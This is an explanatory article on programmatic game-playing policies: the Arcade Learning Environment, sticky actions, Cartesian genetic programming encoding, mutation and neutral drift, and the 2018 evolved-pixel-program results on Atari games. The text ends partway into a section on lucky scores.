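# Game-playing policies written as programs: from Cartesian genetic programming to program synthesis for Atari

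## Games, policies and programs that evolve

A game-playing agent is a program that receives information about a game in progress and chooses what to do next. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose. Most agents today use a neural policy, which stores the rule as numerical weights in a neural network. These weights are not written by hand and are hard to read. A programmatic policy is written as an explicit program, such as a formula, a graph of simple functions, a set of if-then rules or a page of Python.

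Programmers have long written such policies by hand, and researchers study how to make a computer find them. Some methods mutate programs at random and keep those that score better. Others search for programs in a small language designed for the purpose, and the newest have a language model write the code and revise it based on how it played. Many of the experiments use games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. Neural agents have played the same games since the early 2010s, so researchers have plenty of scores for comparison.

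### Pong as a decision problem

In the Atari version of Pong, the agent moves the right-hand paddle and the console moves the left. The console's paddle also follows a programmatic policy, which fits in a cartridge of a few kilobytes. A side scores when the other misses the ball, and the first to 21 points wins. The terms for describing this come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward.

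The *state* is everything that affects what happens next. In Pong, it includes the positions of the ball and paddles, the ball's speed and direction, and the score. The *observation* is the part of the state that the agent receives, such as one picture of the screen. A still picture shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so designers often give the agent the last few pictures together.

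An *action* is one input to the game. The Farama Foundation's *Pong* page lists six: do nothing, fire, right, left, right with fire, and left with fire. The names refer to the controller. On the screen, RIGHT moves the paddle up and LEFT moves it down (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*). The *reward* is +1 when the opponent misses, −1 when the agent misses and 0 the rest of the time. An *episode* is one whole game, and its rewards add up to between −21 and 21.

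Formally, a policy is a function π that gives, for each state *s* and action *a*, the probability of taking *a* in *s*. Simple policies give one action probability 1. Here is one for Pong, with heights in whole pixels counted down from the top of the screen:

```
if ball_y < paddle_y: return RIGHT   # the ball is higher, so go up
if ball_y > paddle_y: return LEFT    # the ball is lower, so go down
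return NOOP                          # level with the ball, so stay
```

In a game like Pong, moving the paddle toward the ball's height is a complete policy, and anyone can see what it does. It may not be enough to win, since the paddle has to arrive in time and the return has to get past the opponent. The policy also relies on something else to find the ball and the paddle in the picture and pass on their heights. A list of objects with their positions and sizes is called an object-level observation, and an agent that gets one starts with much of the work done.

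A neural network with nine parameters can behave identically to the three lines of code. It has two inputs, `ball_y` and `paddle_y`, and three outputs, one per action. Each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and the agent takes the action with the largest output. The output for RIGHT has weight −1 on the ball and +1 on the paddle, LEFT has the reverse, and both have a constant of 0. NOOP has two zero weights and a constant of 0.5. With the ball at 80 and the paddle at 100, RIGHT is 20, LEFT is −20 and NOOP is 0.5, so the agent takes RIGHT, which moves the paddle up. When the heights are equal, RIGHT and LEFT are both 0, so the agent takes NOOP.

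A person can still read nine numbers, but a network that plays from the screen has far too many to read. A colour picture of 210 by 160 pixels is 100,800 numbers, so a single layer of 200 units, each connected to all of them, would need about 20 million weights. Practical designs need far fewer because they apply the same small groups of weights all over the picture, but *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (Daley and Amato, 2021) still puts the usual Atari network at several million parameters, none of which is labelled as standing for an object such as the ball.

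### The Arcade Learning Environment

Nearly all the Atari research uses the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues built on an open-source emulator of the console (*The Arcade Learning Environment*, 2012). ALE gives every game the same interface. The agent sends a joystick action and gets back an observation, and the software works out the reward from the change in the game's score.

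The Atari screen is 210 pixels high and 160 wide. The joystick has three positions on each of two axes and one button, which makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 actions, though many games need fewer. The console's working memory is 128 bytes. Those bytes and the joystick input are enough to infer what the machine will do next, so an agent that reads the memory has the machine's state. In the first benchmarks, simple learners that read the memory still did no better than learners that read the screen, and Bellemare and colleagues concluded that the picture contains structure that is hard to recover from the bits.

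The machine is tiny, but planning by trying every sequence of actions is infeasible. The game runs at 60 frames a second with 18 possible actions per frame, so looking just one second ahead would take 18⁶⁰, or about 10⁷⁵, simulation steps.

Agents rarely choose an action on every frame. With *frame skipping*, the software repeats each chosen action for a fixed number of frames, commonly four or five. With a skip of four, an agent makes 15 decisions a second. The first benchmarks used a skip of five and ended episodes after 18,000 frames, or five minutes of play. Some games need such a limit. In Tennis, for example, an agent can prolong the match forever by never serving.

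The most important setting for judging a policy is how much chance the game involves. Atari games have practically none, so the same inputs from the same start always produce the same game. An agent can therefore find one good sequence of actions and replay it without using what it observes. Such a policy is called *open-loop*. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) tested an algorithm called the Brute, which keeps a tree of every history it has tried, replays the best one and occasionally deviates at random. The Brute averaged 1,432 points in Space Invaders, against 673 for DQN, the best-known neural agent of the time, but only 1.1 points in Freeway, against DQN's 32.2. In an earlier comparison under a different protocol, the Brute beat the best learning method on 45 of 55 games.

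Evolved agents can take the same shortcut. *Evolving simple programs for playing Atari games* (Wilson, Luga and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which Hausknecht and colleagues evolved neural controllers for 61 games with different inputs. Controllers given the screen's pixels performed best on 5 games, while those given a fixed stream of random noise, which contained no information about the game, performed best on 7.

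The remedy that Machado and colleagues proposed is *sticky actions*. On each frame the environment ignores the agent's new choice *a* with probability ς and repeats the action it executed on the frame before:

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

The usual value of ς is 0.25, which the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications* describes as the highest value at which human play-testers noticed no lag. An agent that watches the screen is barely affected, because it can correct on the next frame. With a frame skip of four, the chance that a new action fails to take effect on any of the four frames is 0.25⁴, or 1 in 256. A memorised sequence depends on timing, and the chance that twenty changes of action in a row all take effect immediately is 0.75²⁰, about 0.3 per cent. Consistent with this, the Brute's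 score in Space Invaders fell from 1,432 points to 148, while DQN's rose from 673 to 687.

Weaker kinds of randomness are not enough. Some researchers start each episode with a random number of idle frames, but after those frames the game is as predictable as before, and Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still do well.

Two conventions for running Atari games remain in use. The Farama Foundation's *Environments* page describes two registered versions of each game, one with a frame skip of four and a sticky-action probability of 0.25, and an older, more popular one with neither. A Pong score is hard to interpret without knowing which version produced it.

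### A common scale for scores

Twenty points is close to perfect in Pong and very little in Space Invaders. To compare across games, researchers rescale each score so that random play is 0 and a human reference player is 1:

$$\text{human-normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

Normalised scores from two papers are comparable only if both papers used the same reference scores. The evolved programs of Wilson and colleagues averaged 20 points in Pong. Lu and colleagues use reference scores of −20.7 for random play and 14.6 for human play, which gives a normalised score of (20 + 20.7) / (14.6 + 20.7) = 40.7 / 35.3, or about 1.15. Daley and Amato use 9.3 for human play, which raises the normalised score to 40.7 / 30.0, or about 1.36.

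The range of the scale also varies widely from game to game. The highest possible score in Pong is 21, so the maximum on the scale is about 1.18 with the first set of references. In Breakout, random play scores 1.7 points and the human 30.5, while the results table in *Agent57* (2020) lists 864 points for the neural agent MuZero, which is almost 30 on the scale. An average over many games therefore mostly reflects a few games like Breakout, and the median is safer.

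A score of 1 also does not mean expert play. Wilson and colleagues describe the human reference as a professional games tester, while *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) calls it a beginner baseline and puts the human world records on the same scale, where their median is about 44.

### How a program evolves

Genetic programming searches for programs, such as the three-line Pong policy, by repeated random variation and selection. It starts with random candidates built from *primitives*, the basic operations and sensor readings that a designer makes available. For Pong, these could be `ball_y`, `paddle_y`, the two comparison signs and the names of the actions. Each candidate plays one or more whole episodes, and its score becomes its *fitness*. The algorithm keeps the fitter candidates and makes altered copies of them by mutation (a random change to one part)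 or crossover (an exchange of parts between two parents). The copies then play too, and the cycle repeats until the budget runs out. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Cheng and Jin, 2023) describes the same loop for evolving the weights of neural networks.

A candidate with both comparison signs reversed moves the paddle away from the ball and loses badly. Flipping one sign makes the paddle chase the ball in one direction, which should earn a few more points, and flipping the other completes the policy. Evolution works well when each improvement is one small change away, as it is here. If a program needs three simultaneous changes before it scores any extra points, selection can't guide the search, which has to find all three by chance.

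Fitness is one number for a whole episode. This suits programs well because the evolutionary loop needs no gradient, and swapping `<` for `>` doesn't provide one. But a five-minute episode with a frame skip of four contains 4,500 decisions, and the final score is not enough to identify the mistakes among them.

Sticky actions also make the same program's score vary each time it plays, so picking the top scorer out of thousands partly selects for luck. Machado and colleagues raise this problem about neural agents, where reporting the best score from a training run overstates what the agent can do. Their solution is to evaluate the winner again independently, which applies equally well to evolved programs.

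Candidate programs can take several forms. In an *expression tree*, operations sit at the branching points and readings or constants at the leaves, so `paddle_y - ball_y` is a minus sign with two leaves. A *register program* is a list of instructions that read and write numbered memory cells, so later instructions can reuse earlier results. A *graph* connects functions and allows the same reuse. Cartesian genetic programming encodes the graph as a fixed-length list of numbers. *Source code* is ordinary text in a language such as Python. It is the most familiar form but the least suited to blind mutation, because most random edits produce code that won't run.

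Deep reinforcement learning trains a network by using gradients to make many small adjustments to its weights. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced DQN, or deep Q-network, which estimates the future reward that each action will bring. It trains on past experiences drawn at random from a store, moving each estimate towards the reward that followed plus the best estimate for the next state. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced PPO, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, raising those of actions that turned out better than expected. PPO clips its objective so that moving the policy far in a single update brings no additional gain in the objective.

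### A short history

Alan Turing suggested something like evolving programs in 1950. In 1981 Richard Forsyth evolved small tree-shaped programs that classified crime-scene evidence for the British Home Office. John Koza turned the idea into a field, with a patent in 1988 and a series of books from 1992 onwards, mostly about expression trees. Cartesian genetic programming came out of electronics. Julian Miller and Peter Thomson were evolving digital circuits in 1997, and by 2000 they had turned their circuit encoding into a general way of representing programs.

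The first evolved Atari players, from 2012, were neural networks with evolved weights and wiring. In 2017, Kelly and Heywood evolved graphs of small programs that read a simplified grid version of the screen. A year later, Wilson, Miller and colleagues applied Cartesian genetic programming to the raw pixels of 61 games. In the 2020s, researchers began to use language models for the variation step, which can propose edits to source code that usually leave it runnable.

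## How Cartesian genetic programming encodes and changes a program

Cartesian genetic programming (CGP) represents a program as a set of connected function nodes, just as a digital circuit is a set of logic gates joined by wires. A fixed-length list of numbers, called the *genome*, encodes the nodes and their connections.

### From a grid to a single row

In the original form, the nodes sit in a grid of R rows and C columns, with the program's inputs on the left. A node reads only from earlier columns, and a setting called *levels-back*, L, limits how many columns back it can read. With L = 1, each node reads only from the column before its own.

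Most current versions, including that of Wilson and colleagues, use a single row. If levels-back is unrestricted, each node can read any program input and any node to its left. The row can then express every loop-free graph of that size, because the nodes of such a graph can always be ordered so that each comes after the nodes it reads.

The usual genome consists of whole numbers. Each node has one *function gene*, which gives the number of a function in a list, and several *connection genes*, which give the numbers of the nodes or inputs it reads. If function 1 is OR, the genes 1, 0, 1 mean "OR of inputs 0 and 1". Each program output has one *output gene*, which gives the number of the node that supplies it. If functions take at most k inputs, the genome has k + 1 numbers per node plus one per output (Dang, Kalkreuth and Opris, 2026, *Runtime Analysis of Cartesian Genetic Programming in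 Evolving Boolean Functions*).

Decoding starts at the outputs and follows the connections back to the inputs. The nodes it reaches are *active*, and the rest are *inactive*. Inactive nodes are in the genome but don't affect the result, so the computer can skip them. A genome of fixed length can therefore hold programs of many sizes, up to a maximum.

### Four numbers per node

Wilson and colleagues use a genome of decimal numbers between 0 and 1. Each node has four: two connection genes, a function gene and a parameter gene. With C program nodes the genome length is

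$$G = n_{output} + 4C$$

Their Atari programs have 40 nodes, so a program for Pong, with six actions, is a list of 166 numbers.

Decoding turns each number into a whole number by scaling it and rounding down. Suppose there are N nodes in total, counting the program inputs, and the numbering starts at 0. For node *n*, a connection gene *x* leads to node

$$i = \left\lfloor N x\left(\frac{n}{N} + r\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)\right)\right\rfloor = \lfloor x\,(n + r(N-n))\rfloor$$

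where *r* is a setting for loops. At r = 0 this reduces to ⌊xn⌋, which is always a node to the left.

Wilson and colleagues printed the formula without the first N, but without it almost every connection would round down to node 0. *Positional Cartesian Genetic Programming* (Wilson, Miller and colleagues, 2018) gives the same expression as a position between 0 and 1 along the row, and the connection then goes to the nearest node. Multiplying by N converts that position into a node number.

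The parameter gene is stretched to the range from −1 to 1, so a gene of 0.8 becomes a parameter of 0.6. The program multiplies the node's result by this parameter, and some functions also use it directly. For example, the function CONST returns the parameter, so a CONST node with parameter 0.6 outputs 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

### Decoding and mutating a small genome

Here is a genome for a simplified Pong agent. Input 0 is `ball_y` and input 1 is `paddle_y`, both rescaled to run from 0 at the top of the screen to 1 at the bottom. The genome has four program nodes, numbered 2 to 5, and three outputs, for NOOP, RIGHT (up) and LEFT (down). The function list is 0 = less than, 1 = greater than, 2 = average, 3 = CONST. A comparison returns 1 if true and 0 if false. The loop setting r is 0.

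```
outputs  0.6  0.4  0.7
node 2   0.3  0.7  0.1  1.0
node 3   0.5  0.2  0.9  0.8
node 4   0.6  0.8  0.2  1.0
node 5   0.1  0.3  0.6  1.0
```

Node 2's connection genes give 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 and 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, which round down to inputs 0 and 1. Its function gene gives 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, which rounds down to function 0. Node 2 is therefore `ball_y < paddle_y`. The other nodes decode in the same way:

| Node | Function | Reads | Meaning |
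|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | less than | 0, 1 | is the ball higher than the paddle? |
| 3 | CONST | nothing | 0.36 |
| 4 | less than | 2, 3 | is node 2 below 0.36? |
| 5 | average | 0, 1 | midpoint of the two heights |

Multiplying the output genes by 6 and rounding down gives node 3 for NOOP, node 2 for RIGHT and node 4 for LEFT. Tracing back from these three nodes reaches nodes 2, 3 and 4. Nothing uses node 5, so it is inactive.

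With the ball at 0.4 and the paddle at 0.5, node 2 outputs 1, node 3 outputs 0.36 and node 4 outputs 0. RIGHT has the largest output, so the paddle moves up towards the ball. The program's one flaw is that when the heights are equal, node 2 outputs 0, node 4 outputs 1 and the paddle moves down unnecessarily.

Changing node 5's function gene from 0.6 to 0.4 changes its function to "greater than", so the node now tests whether the ball is lower than the paddle. Node 5 is still inactive, so the agent plays exactly as before.

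The next mutation changes the output gene for LEFT from 0.7 to 0.9, which moves that output from node 4 to node 5. Output genes are always active, so the mutation takes effect at once. Node 5 becomes active and node 4 becomes inactive. With equal heights, RIGHT and LEFT are now both 0, so the policy picks NOOP, whose output is 0.36. The genome now encodes the three-line Pong policy.

The order of the mutations matters. If the second mutation had come first, LEFT would have taken its value from the midpoint of the two heights. With the ball at 0.3 and the paddle at 0.2, that midpoint is 0.25. Because 0.25 is less than 0.36, the paddle would have stayed still while the ball passed below it.

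### Loops and memory

A loop-free program like this one has no memory, so it can't detect which way the ball is moving. Setting *r* above 0 lets a node also read itself and nodes to its right. At *r* = 1, it can read any node in the row. The Atari programs use *r* = 0.1. With three inputs and 40 program nodes, the first program node can then read the inputs, itself and the next three nodes.

A program with loops has no set order of calculation, so Wilson and colleagues run it in steps. Every node's value starts at 0. At each step, the program receives new inputs, and each node computes once from those inputs and the node values of the previous step. Suppose node 5 copies `ball_y` and node 3 subtracts node 5 from `ball_y`. Node 3 then subtracts the ball's previous height from its current height, so the sign of the result gives the ball's vertical direction.

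The best amount of recurrence seems to depend on the rest of the method. The automatic parameter search in *Positional Cartesian Genetic Programming* gave r = 0.6 for ordinary CGP on simulated walking robots, 0.2 on classification and 0.1 on regression. It gave 0.1 on the robots for a variant in which the nodes' positions also evolve.

### One function for numbers and images

The Pong example assumes that something else has already found the ball. An Atari program that works from the screen receives three matrices, which hold the red, green and blue values of the pixels, and must reduce them to one number per action. If each function accepted only one type of input, most random connections would be invalid.

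*Mixed-type* CGP solves this by defining every function for every combination of numbers and matrices. The idea goes back to Harding, Graziano and colleagues (2012), in *MT-CGP*. In the version of Wilson and colleagues, arithmetic and comparisons apply to each element of a matrix separately. For example, "greater than", given the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.2 & 0.8\\ 0.4 & 0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

and the number 0.5, returns a matrix with 0 in the left column and 1 in the right. A MEAN node that reads this matrix returns 0.5, the share of pixels brighter than the threshold. Two nodes are therefore enough to measure how much of a picture is bright.

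Other rules deal with the awkward cases:

- Functions that need a matrix, such as MEAN or the standard deviation, pass a single number through unchanged.
- Functions that need a number take the average of a matrix, and so does the final choice of action.
- If two matrices differ in size, the program cuts both to the smaller size in each dimension. Wilson and colleagues also tried padding the smaller matrix, but the evolved programs then depended heavily on the padding value.
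- Results outside the range from −1 to 1 are clipped to it, and undefined results become 0.

With these rules, any node can read any other and every genome is a valid program.

The approach came from image processing. Harding and colleagues later built CGP-IP, a system whose primitives include operations from OpenCV, a standard computer-vision library. They used it to evolve filters for removing noise, processing medical images and detecting objects with robots. Image filters are easier to evolve than game players in one respect, because the fitness function can compare a filter's output with a correct answer, whereas a game provides only a score. According to *Cartesian Genetic Programming* (Kalkreuth, Cussat-Blanc and Wilson, 2025), about ten annotated images can be enough to evolve a program that outlines objects.

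### One parent and λ offspring

Most CGP systems use an algorithm called 1+λ (λ is the Greek letter lambda), which keeps a single parent:

1. Generate a random genome and measure its fitness. This is the first parent.
2. Make λ mutated copies of the parent and measure the fitness of each.
3. If the best copy scores at least as well as the parent, it becomes the new parent.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

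A typical λ is 4 or 5. Wilson and colleagues used 9, which they chose by automatic search. Their budget of 10,000 evaluations allowed about 1,100 generations. Kalkreuth and colleagues report that λ = 1 was often best for evolving logic functions, while values above 4 worked well on several regression problems, where the task is to find a formula that fits data.

Mutation replaces randomly chosen genes with new random values. Wilson and colleagues change 10 per cent of the node genes and 60 per cent of the output genes each time. For Pong, that is 16 of the 160 node genes and three or four of the six output genes.

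At much lower mutation rates, many offspring differ from their parent only in inactive genes. Each of these runs the same program as its parent, but measuring its fitness takes another whole episode. To avoid this, Brian Goldman and William Punch proposed *single active-gene mutation*, which keeps changing random genes until it has changed an active one. It also removes the need to choose a mutation rate.

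Step 3 lets an offspring that ties with its parent replace it so that changes that don't affect fitness can accumulate, a process called *neutral drift*. In the Pong example, the change to node 5 leaves the score the same, but once the altered genome replaces its parent, one more mutation can produce the improvement. If the parent were kept after a tie, both changes would have to happen in the same mutation.

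The tie rule works less reliably when sticky actions make scores vary. An offspring with the same active program as its parent may score higher or lower by luck, so chance decides whether its silent changes survive.

### Whether neutral drift helps

Much of the evidence comes from evolving logic circuits. Kalkreuth and colleagues cite several studies that found neutral mutations important. One of these made the comparison on a circuit that multiplies two three-bit numbers, with 100 runs of 10 million generations each. Julian Miller and Stephen Smith, who also studied logic functions, found that the search needed the fewest evaluations when 95 per cent of the genes were inactive.

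These results don't show that inactive genes are the reason, because active genes can drift too. In the Pong genome, changing node 3's parameter gene from 0.8 to 0.7 lowers the constant from 0.36 to 0.16. The node is active, but the agent makes the same choices as before because the comparisons return only 0 or 1. *Evolving Graphs with Semantic Neutral Drift* (2018) calls this *implicit* drift and calls drift in inactive genes *explicit*. It describes neutral drift as controversial, but cites an experiment that isolated explicit drift and found that it adds a benefit beyond that of implicit drift.

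Dang and colleagues proved that accepting ties can speed up the search. They studied an algorithm with one parent and one offspring that uses single active-gene mutation to build an AND function, which is true only when all *n* inputs are true, from *D* two-input AND gates. The expected number of evaluations grows no faster than *nD*⁴ if ties replace the parent, and no faster than *nD*⁵ if only improvements do. These upper bounds alone don't prove a gap. But with the minimum number of gates, *n* − 1, they showed that the version that accepts only improvements needs on the order of *n*⁶ evaluations from some starting programs, while the version that accepts ties never needs more than the order of *n*⁵.

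The difference arises when a program needs every connection it has but is still missing one input. Under strict selection, a single mutation has to connect an inactive gate to both the missing input and the existing program, and activate it. If ties are allowed, the search can first add a gate that repeats something the program already computes. This leaves the result unchanged but creates a spare connection, which a later mutation can point at the missing input. The speed-up in this proof therefore comes from redundant *active* gates, so the proof supports accepting ties more than a special role for inactive genes.

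Extra nodes helped considerably in the experiments. With nine inputs, nine gates and strict selection, none of 30 runs finished within a million evaluations. With 27 gates, all 30 finished, in a median of 104 evaluations.

Drift can't replace a useful fitness signal, though. Dang and colleagues also studied XOR, which is true when an odd number of inputs are true. Every incorrect program built from XOR gates is wrong on exactly half the cases, so they all have the same fitness and the search moves among them at random. With barely more than the minimum number of gates, the search almost certainly takes exponential time. Selection is equally unable to distinguish between early programs in a game where they all score zero.

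It is unclear how far the benefits of drift extend beyond logic functions. Kalkreuth found that small genomes, which have less room for inactive genes, can work well on regression problems, and Kalkreuth and colleagues list as an open question whether neutrality sometimes hinders the search. For the Atari programs, mutations that affect only inactive genes can hardly matter, because each mutation also changes more than half of the output genes. But inactive nodes can still change alongside the active genes and come into use later.

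### Why crossover is difficult

Crossover is standard in most genetic programming but rare in CGP, because a connection gene refers to a position in the genome, and different parents can have different functions at the same position. For example, node 4 in the Pong genome tests whether node 2 is less than node 3. If node 4 were copied into another genome, it would compare whatever was at nodes 2 and 3 there.

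Miller tried crossover in 1999 and found it added nothing. In 2007, Janet Clegg and colleagues switched to decimal genomes and took weighted averages of two parents' genes. This looked promising on two regression problems, but later studies on more problems found no advantage. In 2017, Kalkreuth and colleagues introduced *subgraph crossover*, which cuts both parents within the range of their active nodes, joins a piece from each, and rewires a connection so that both pieces stay active.

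Kocherovsky and Banzhaf (2025), in *Node Preservation and its Effect on Crossover in Cartesian Genetic Programming*, tested the simpler idea of never splitting a node's genes between parents. They compared twelve combinations of crossover and mutation on ten regression problems, with 50 runs of each. They estimated the probability that each combination would produce the best program of the twelve, which would be 0.083 if all were equally good. For crossover at a single cut with ordinary mutation, keeping nodes whole raised this probability from 0.063 to 0.100. Subgraph crossover did best, at 0.127.

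Standard CGP, with one parent, four offspring and no crossover, came last at 0.030. This is not a fair test of crossover, because standard CGP evaluated about a tenth as many programs as the methods with crossover. All the methods ran for 6,000 generations, but standard CGP produced four offspring per generation and the others produced 40. The comparison between whole and split nodes doesn't have this problem, because both used the same population size.

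Other researchers have changed the encoding. Nodes near the left of the row are more likely to be active, because more nodes can take input from them. Goldman and Punch's *reorder* operation shuffles the active nodes along the genome without changing the program, and Henning Cui and colleagues found that it can make crossover useful. *Positional Cartesian Genetic Programming* gives each node an extra gene for its position. A node copied into another genome then connects to the same positions, although different nodes may be there.

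### Compared with trees and registers

An expression tree cannot share a result between branches. The original Pong genome uses node 2 twice, for RIGHT and inside node 4, and also uses node 3 twice. Written as trees, the policy would need one tree per action, with the ball comparison and the constant repeated wherever they are needed. Trees also tend to *bloat*, growing larger over the generations without becoming much better. The fixed length of a CGP genome limits this growth.

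Register programs can share results, as CGP programs can. *Policy Search through Genetic Programming and LLM-assisted Curriculum Learning* (Jorgensen, Nadizar and colleagues, 2026) uses both forms to evolve players for Connect-4 and Super Mario Bros. With two-input functions, a register instruction takes four numbers and a CGP node encoded in whole numbers takes three, because the instruction also needs a number for the register it writes to. Kocherovsky and Banzhaf suggest that registers may be why crossover works better in register programs, because a useful piece of code can keep reading and writing the same registers after it moves, while a CGP node depends on its neighbours' numbers.

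CGP's encoding is more flexible than a tree, but it can be slower to search. On the nine-input AND task under strict selection, the tree-based methods that Dang and colleagues tested needed medians of 47 and 57 evaluations, about half as many as CGP needed even with 27 gates.

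## Evolved pixel programs on Atari games

In 2018, Dennis Wilson, Sylvain Cussat-Blanc, Hervé Luga and Julian Miller used CGP to evolve programs that play Atari games from the screen. Nobody had used CGP to play games before, and no earlier genetic programming method had worked from raw pixels alone. The programs did very well on a few games and badly on many others. Some of the high scores came from programs that hardly used the screen.

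### The 2018 experiment

Each program turns the pixels' red, green and blue values into one number per legal action, and the agent takes the action with the largest number. Wilson and colleagues let each of the 40 nodes apply one of more than fifty functions: arithmetic, statistics such as the mean and standard deviation, comparisons, and list operations that split, index, reverse or shift a matrix. They used no image-processing library, so no function finds an edge or an object, and a program that follows a ball has to locate it with these basic operations.

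They ran evolution five times for each game, with λ = 9 and 10,000 evaluations per run. Each evaluation lasted until the game ended or reached 18,000 frames, not counting skipped ones, so a run used at most 180 million frames. The games used sticky actions with the usual probability of 0.25.

The automatic tuning program irace chose the number of nodes, the loop setting, λ and the two mutation rates. It tested settings on nine games: Boxing, Centipede, Demon Attack, Enduro, Freeway, Kung-Fu Master, Pong, River Raid and Space Invaders. All nine also appear in the results, so their scores don't independently test the settings. But the tuning doesn't seem to explain the successes, because most came on other games and the programs did badly on several of the nine.

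### Scores against the agents of the time

Wilson and colleagues compared their programs with seven published agents. Five were deep neural agents from 2015 and 2016. Three of these were improved versions of DQN, and two were versions of A3C, a method that trains one network on several copies of the game at once. The other two agents, HyperNEAT and tangled program graphs, were evolved. HyperNEAT evolves neural networks, while tangled program graphs are teams of small programs.

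CGP had the best score on eight games and tied for best on one. The table lists those eight wins, followed by four of its worst defeats. The CGP scores are averages over the five runs.

| Game | CGP programs | Best other agent | Used for tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender | 993,010 | 233,022 | no |
| Solaris | 8,324 | 2,238 | no |
| Gravitar | 2,350 | 787 | no |
| Asteroids | 9,412 | 5,093 | no |
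| Kung-Fu Master | 57,400 | 40,835 | yes |
| Yars' Revenge | 28,838 | 25,977 | no |
| James Bond | 6,130 | 5,660 | no |
| Pong | 20 | 19.1 | yes |
| Breakout | 13.2 | 766.8 | no |
| Space Invaders | 1,001 | 23,846 | yes |
| Demon Attack | 2,387 | 115,202 | yes |
| Star Gunner | 2,320 | 164,766 | no |

The wins vary a lot in size. In Defender, the programs scored four times as much as the best neural agent. In James Bond, they led HyperNEAT by 470 points, but the paper gives a spread of ±3,183 across the five runs, so that win could easily be luck. In Pong, the neural agents were already close to the maximum score, so the programs could improve on them only slightly.

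The programs also outscored the human games tester on 16 games, but a good rank can mean little. In Tennis, the human lost by an average of 8.9 points, while the programs scored exactly 0 in every run, which is the score an agent gets if it never serves. In Pitfall, CGP and HyperNEAT tied for the best result with a score of 0, but only because every other neural agent had a negative score.

*Genetic Algorithms Are a Competitive Alternative for Training Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that even random search, which generates networks at random and keeps the best, outscored DQN on 3 of 13 Atari games and A3C on 6 of 13. The evolved programs' eight wins in 2018 therefore don't show that they generally played nearly as well as neural agents, which have improved greatly since then.

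Wilson and colleagues were cautious about the comparison because they took the other agents' scores from published papers. Those papers often report averages but sometimes only a single episode, and they differ in how the games were started.

### A punch, a corner and a boxer

Because the programs are small, the researchers could trace which nodes led to each action and work out how some of the best ones win.

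In Kung-Fu Master, the player fights enemies who attack from both sides. One evolved program scored 57,800 points by alternating between a crouching punch and a sideways movement. The punch defeats enemies, and crouching avoids about half of the bullets by making the fighter a smaller target. The sideways movement sometimes dodges an attack at close range. In most cases, the program chooses the punch based on the average pixel value of one of its three inputs, so it does not need to find the enemies.

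The Centipede player is simpler still. In this game, a centipede and other creatures come down the screen towards the player, who shoots at them from the bottom. A program from early in evolution holds the joystick down and left and fires on every turn. Its other outputs are always zero, so it does nothing else. The bottom left corner is safe from most enemies, and the strategy gets a high score without any pixel input. Programs from later in the run use the screen to dodge, but most go back to the corner afterwards.

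The final Centipede programs averaged 24,708 points. The human tester scored 11,963 and the best deep neural agent 4,881.

The Boxing player advances slowly, jabbing, until it has pinned the console's boxer against the ropes. To do this, it has to move and punch according to where its opponent is. Its program is larger than the other two and processes the pixels more extensively. The player averaged 38.4 points, well above the human's 4.3 but only about half the best neural agent's 77.3.

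### Why whole-episode scores favour simple policies

Wilson and colleagues blame the fitness measure. It covers a whole episode, so a policy survives if it does well on average. In Kung-Fu Master, the crouching punch works against most attacks. A program that also uses high kicks exposes the fighter more often and scores lower overall, even if a high kick would sometimes have been the better move.

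Suppose a Centipede program stays in the corner, earns 10 points a second and survives for 100 seconds, scoring 1,000 points. A mutated copy leaves the corner to chase targets and earns 20 points a second, but it can't dodge and survives for only 30 seconds. It scores 600, so selection discards it. One more mutation might have let it dodge and survive for 80 seconds, scoring 1,600 points, but a search with a single parent can't keep the 600-point program while it looks for that mutation. The corner program is a *local optimum*, meaning that it beats its close variants although better programs exist further away.

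Deep reinforcement learning gets more information from a game than evolutionary methods do. DQN learns from individual steps, so it can raise its estimate for one action in one kind of situation while leaving most other estimates roughly unchanged. Wilson and colleagues suspect that this difference is why the evolutionary methods tend to succeed and fail on the same games. The scores fit that idea. In Double Dunk, a basketball game, all three evolutionary methods scored 2. In Centipede, all three scored more than 24,000 and no deep neural agent reached 5,000. In Breakout, HyperNEAT scored 2.8 and CGP 13.2, while every deep neural agent scored more than 360.

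Constant policies are also easy to encode. One output must be a positive constant and the rest zero, and many combinations of functions produce constants. Wilson and colleagues noticed that evolution sometimes used functions outside their normal range to produce them. For example, 1/x is at least 1 when 0 < x ≤ 1. The program clips the result to 1 and multiplies it by the node's parameter, so the node returns the same number for every x in that range.

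Using the screen well is much harder. The easiest way to turn a matrix into a number is to take its mean, but the screen has 33,600 pixels, so an eight-pixel object that appears at full brightness on a black background changes the mean of a colour by only about 0.0002. A program that compares these means will respond to a change of scene but hardly at all to a small moving object. This may partly explain the poor scores in Breakout, where the player has to return a small ball. It can't be the whole reason, because the programs scored 20 in Pong, which also depends on a small ball.

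Sticky actions disrupt memorised sequences but not constant policies, because repeating the previous action has no effect if the agent always chooses the same one. The Centipede program would therefore play the same way with or without sticky actions.

Holding down each possible action for whole episodes and reporting the best result would show how much of an evolved program's score a constant action can earn. This baseline takes at most 18 short trials per game, but Wilson and colleagues' comparison table does not include it.

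They acknowledge the problem, calling the simplicity of some programs disconcerting and writing that such agents "do not seem as if they have learned about the game". It may be less worrying than they suggest, since the task was to score points, the strategies are legal, and one of the researchers found that repeating the crouching punch by hand scored better than playing normally. But a score earned by staying in a safe corner is weak evidence that the method can evolve a program that reacts to the screen, and the result on Boxing is better evidence.

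### Lucky scores and the 2020 retest

Another problem with the 2018 scores is that each program's fitness was measured only once, in games that involve chance. The parent keeps its recorded score until an offspring equals or beats it, so a mediocre program that scores well by luck can remain the parent for a long time.

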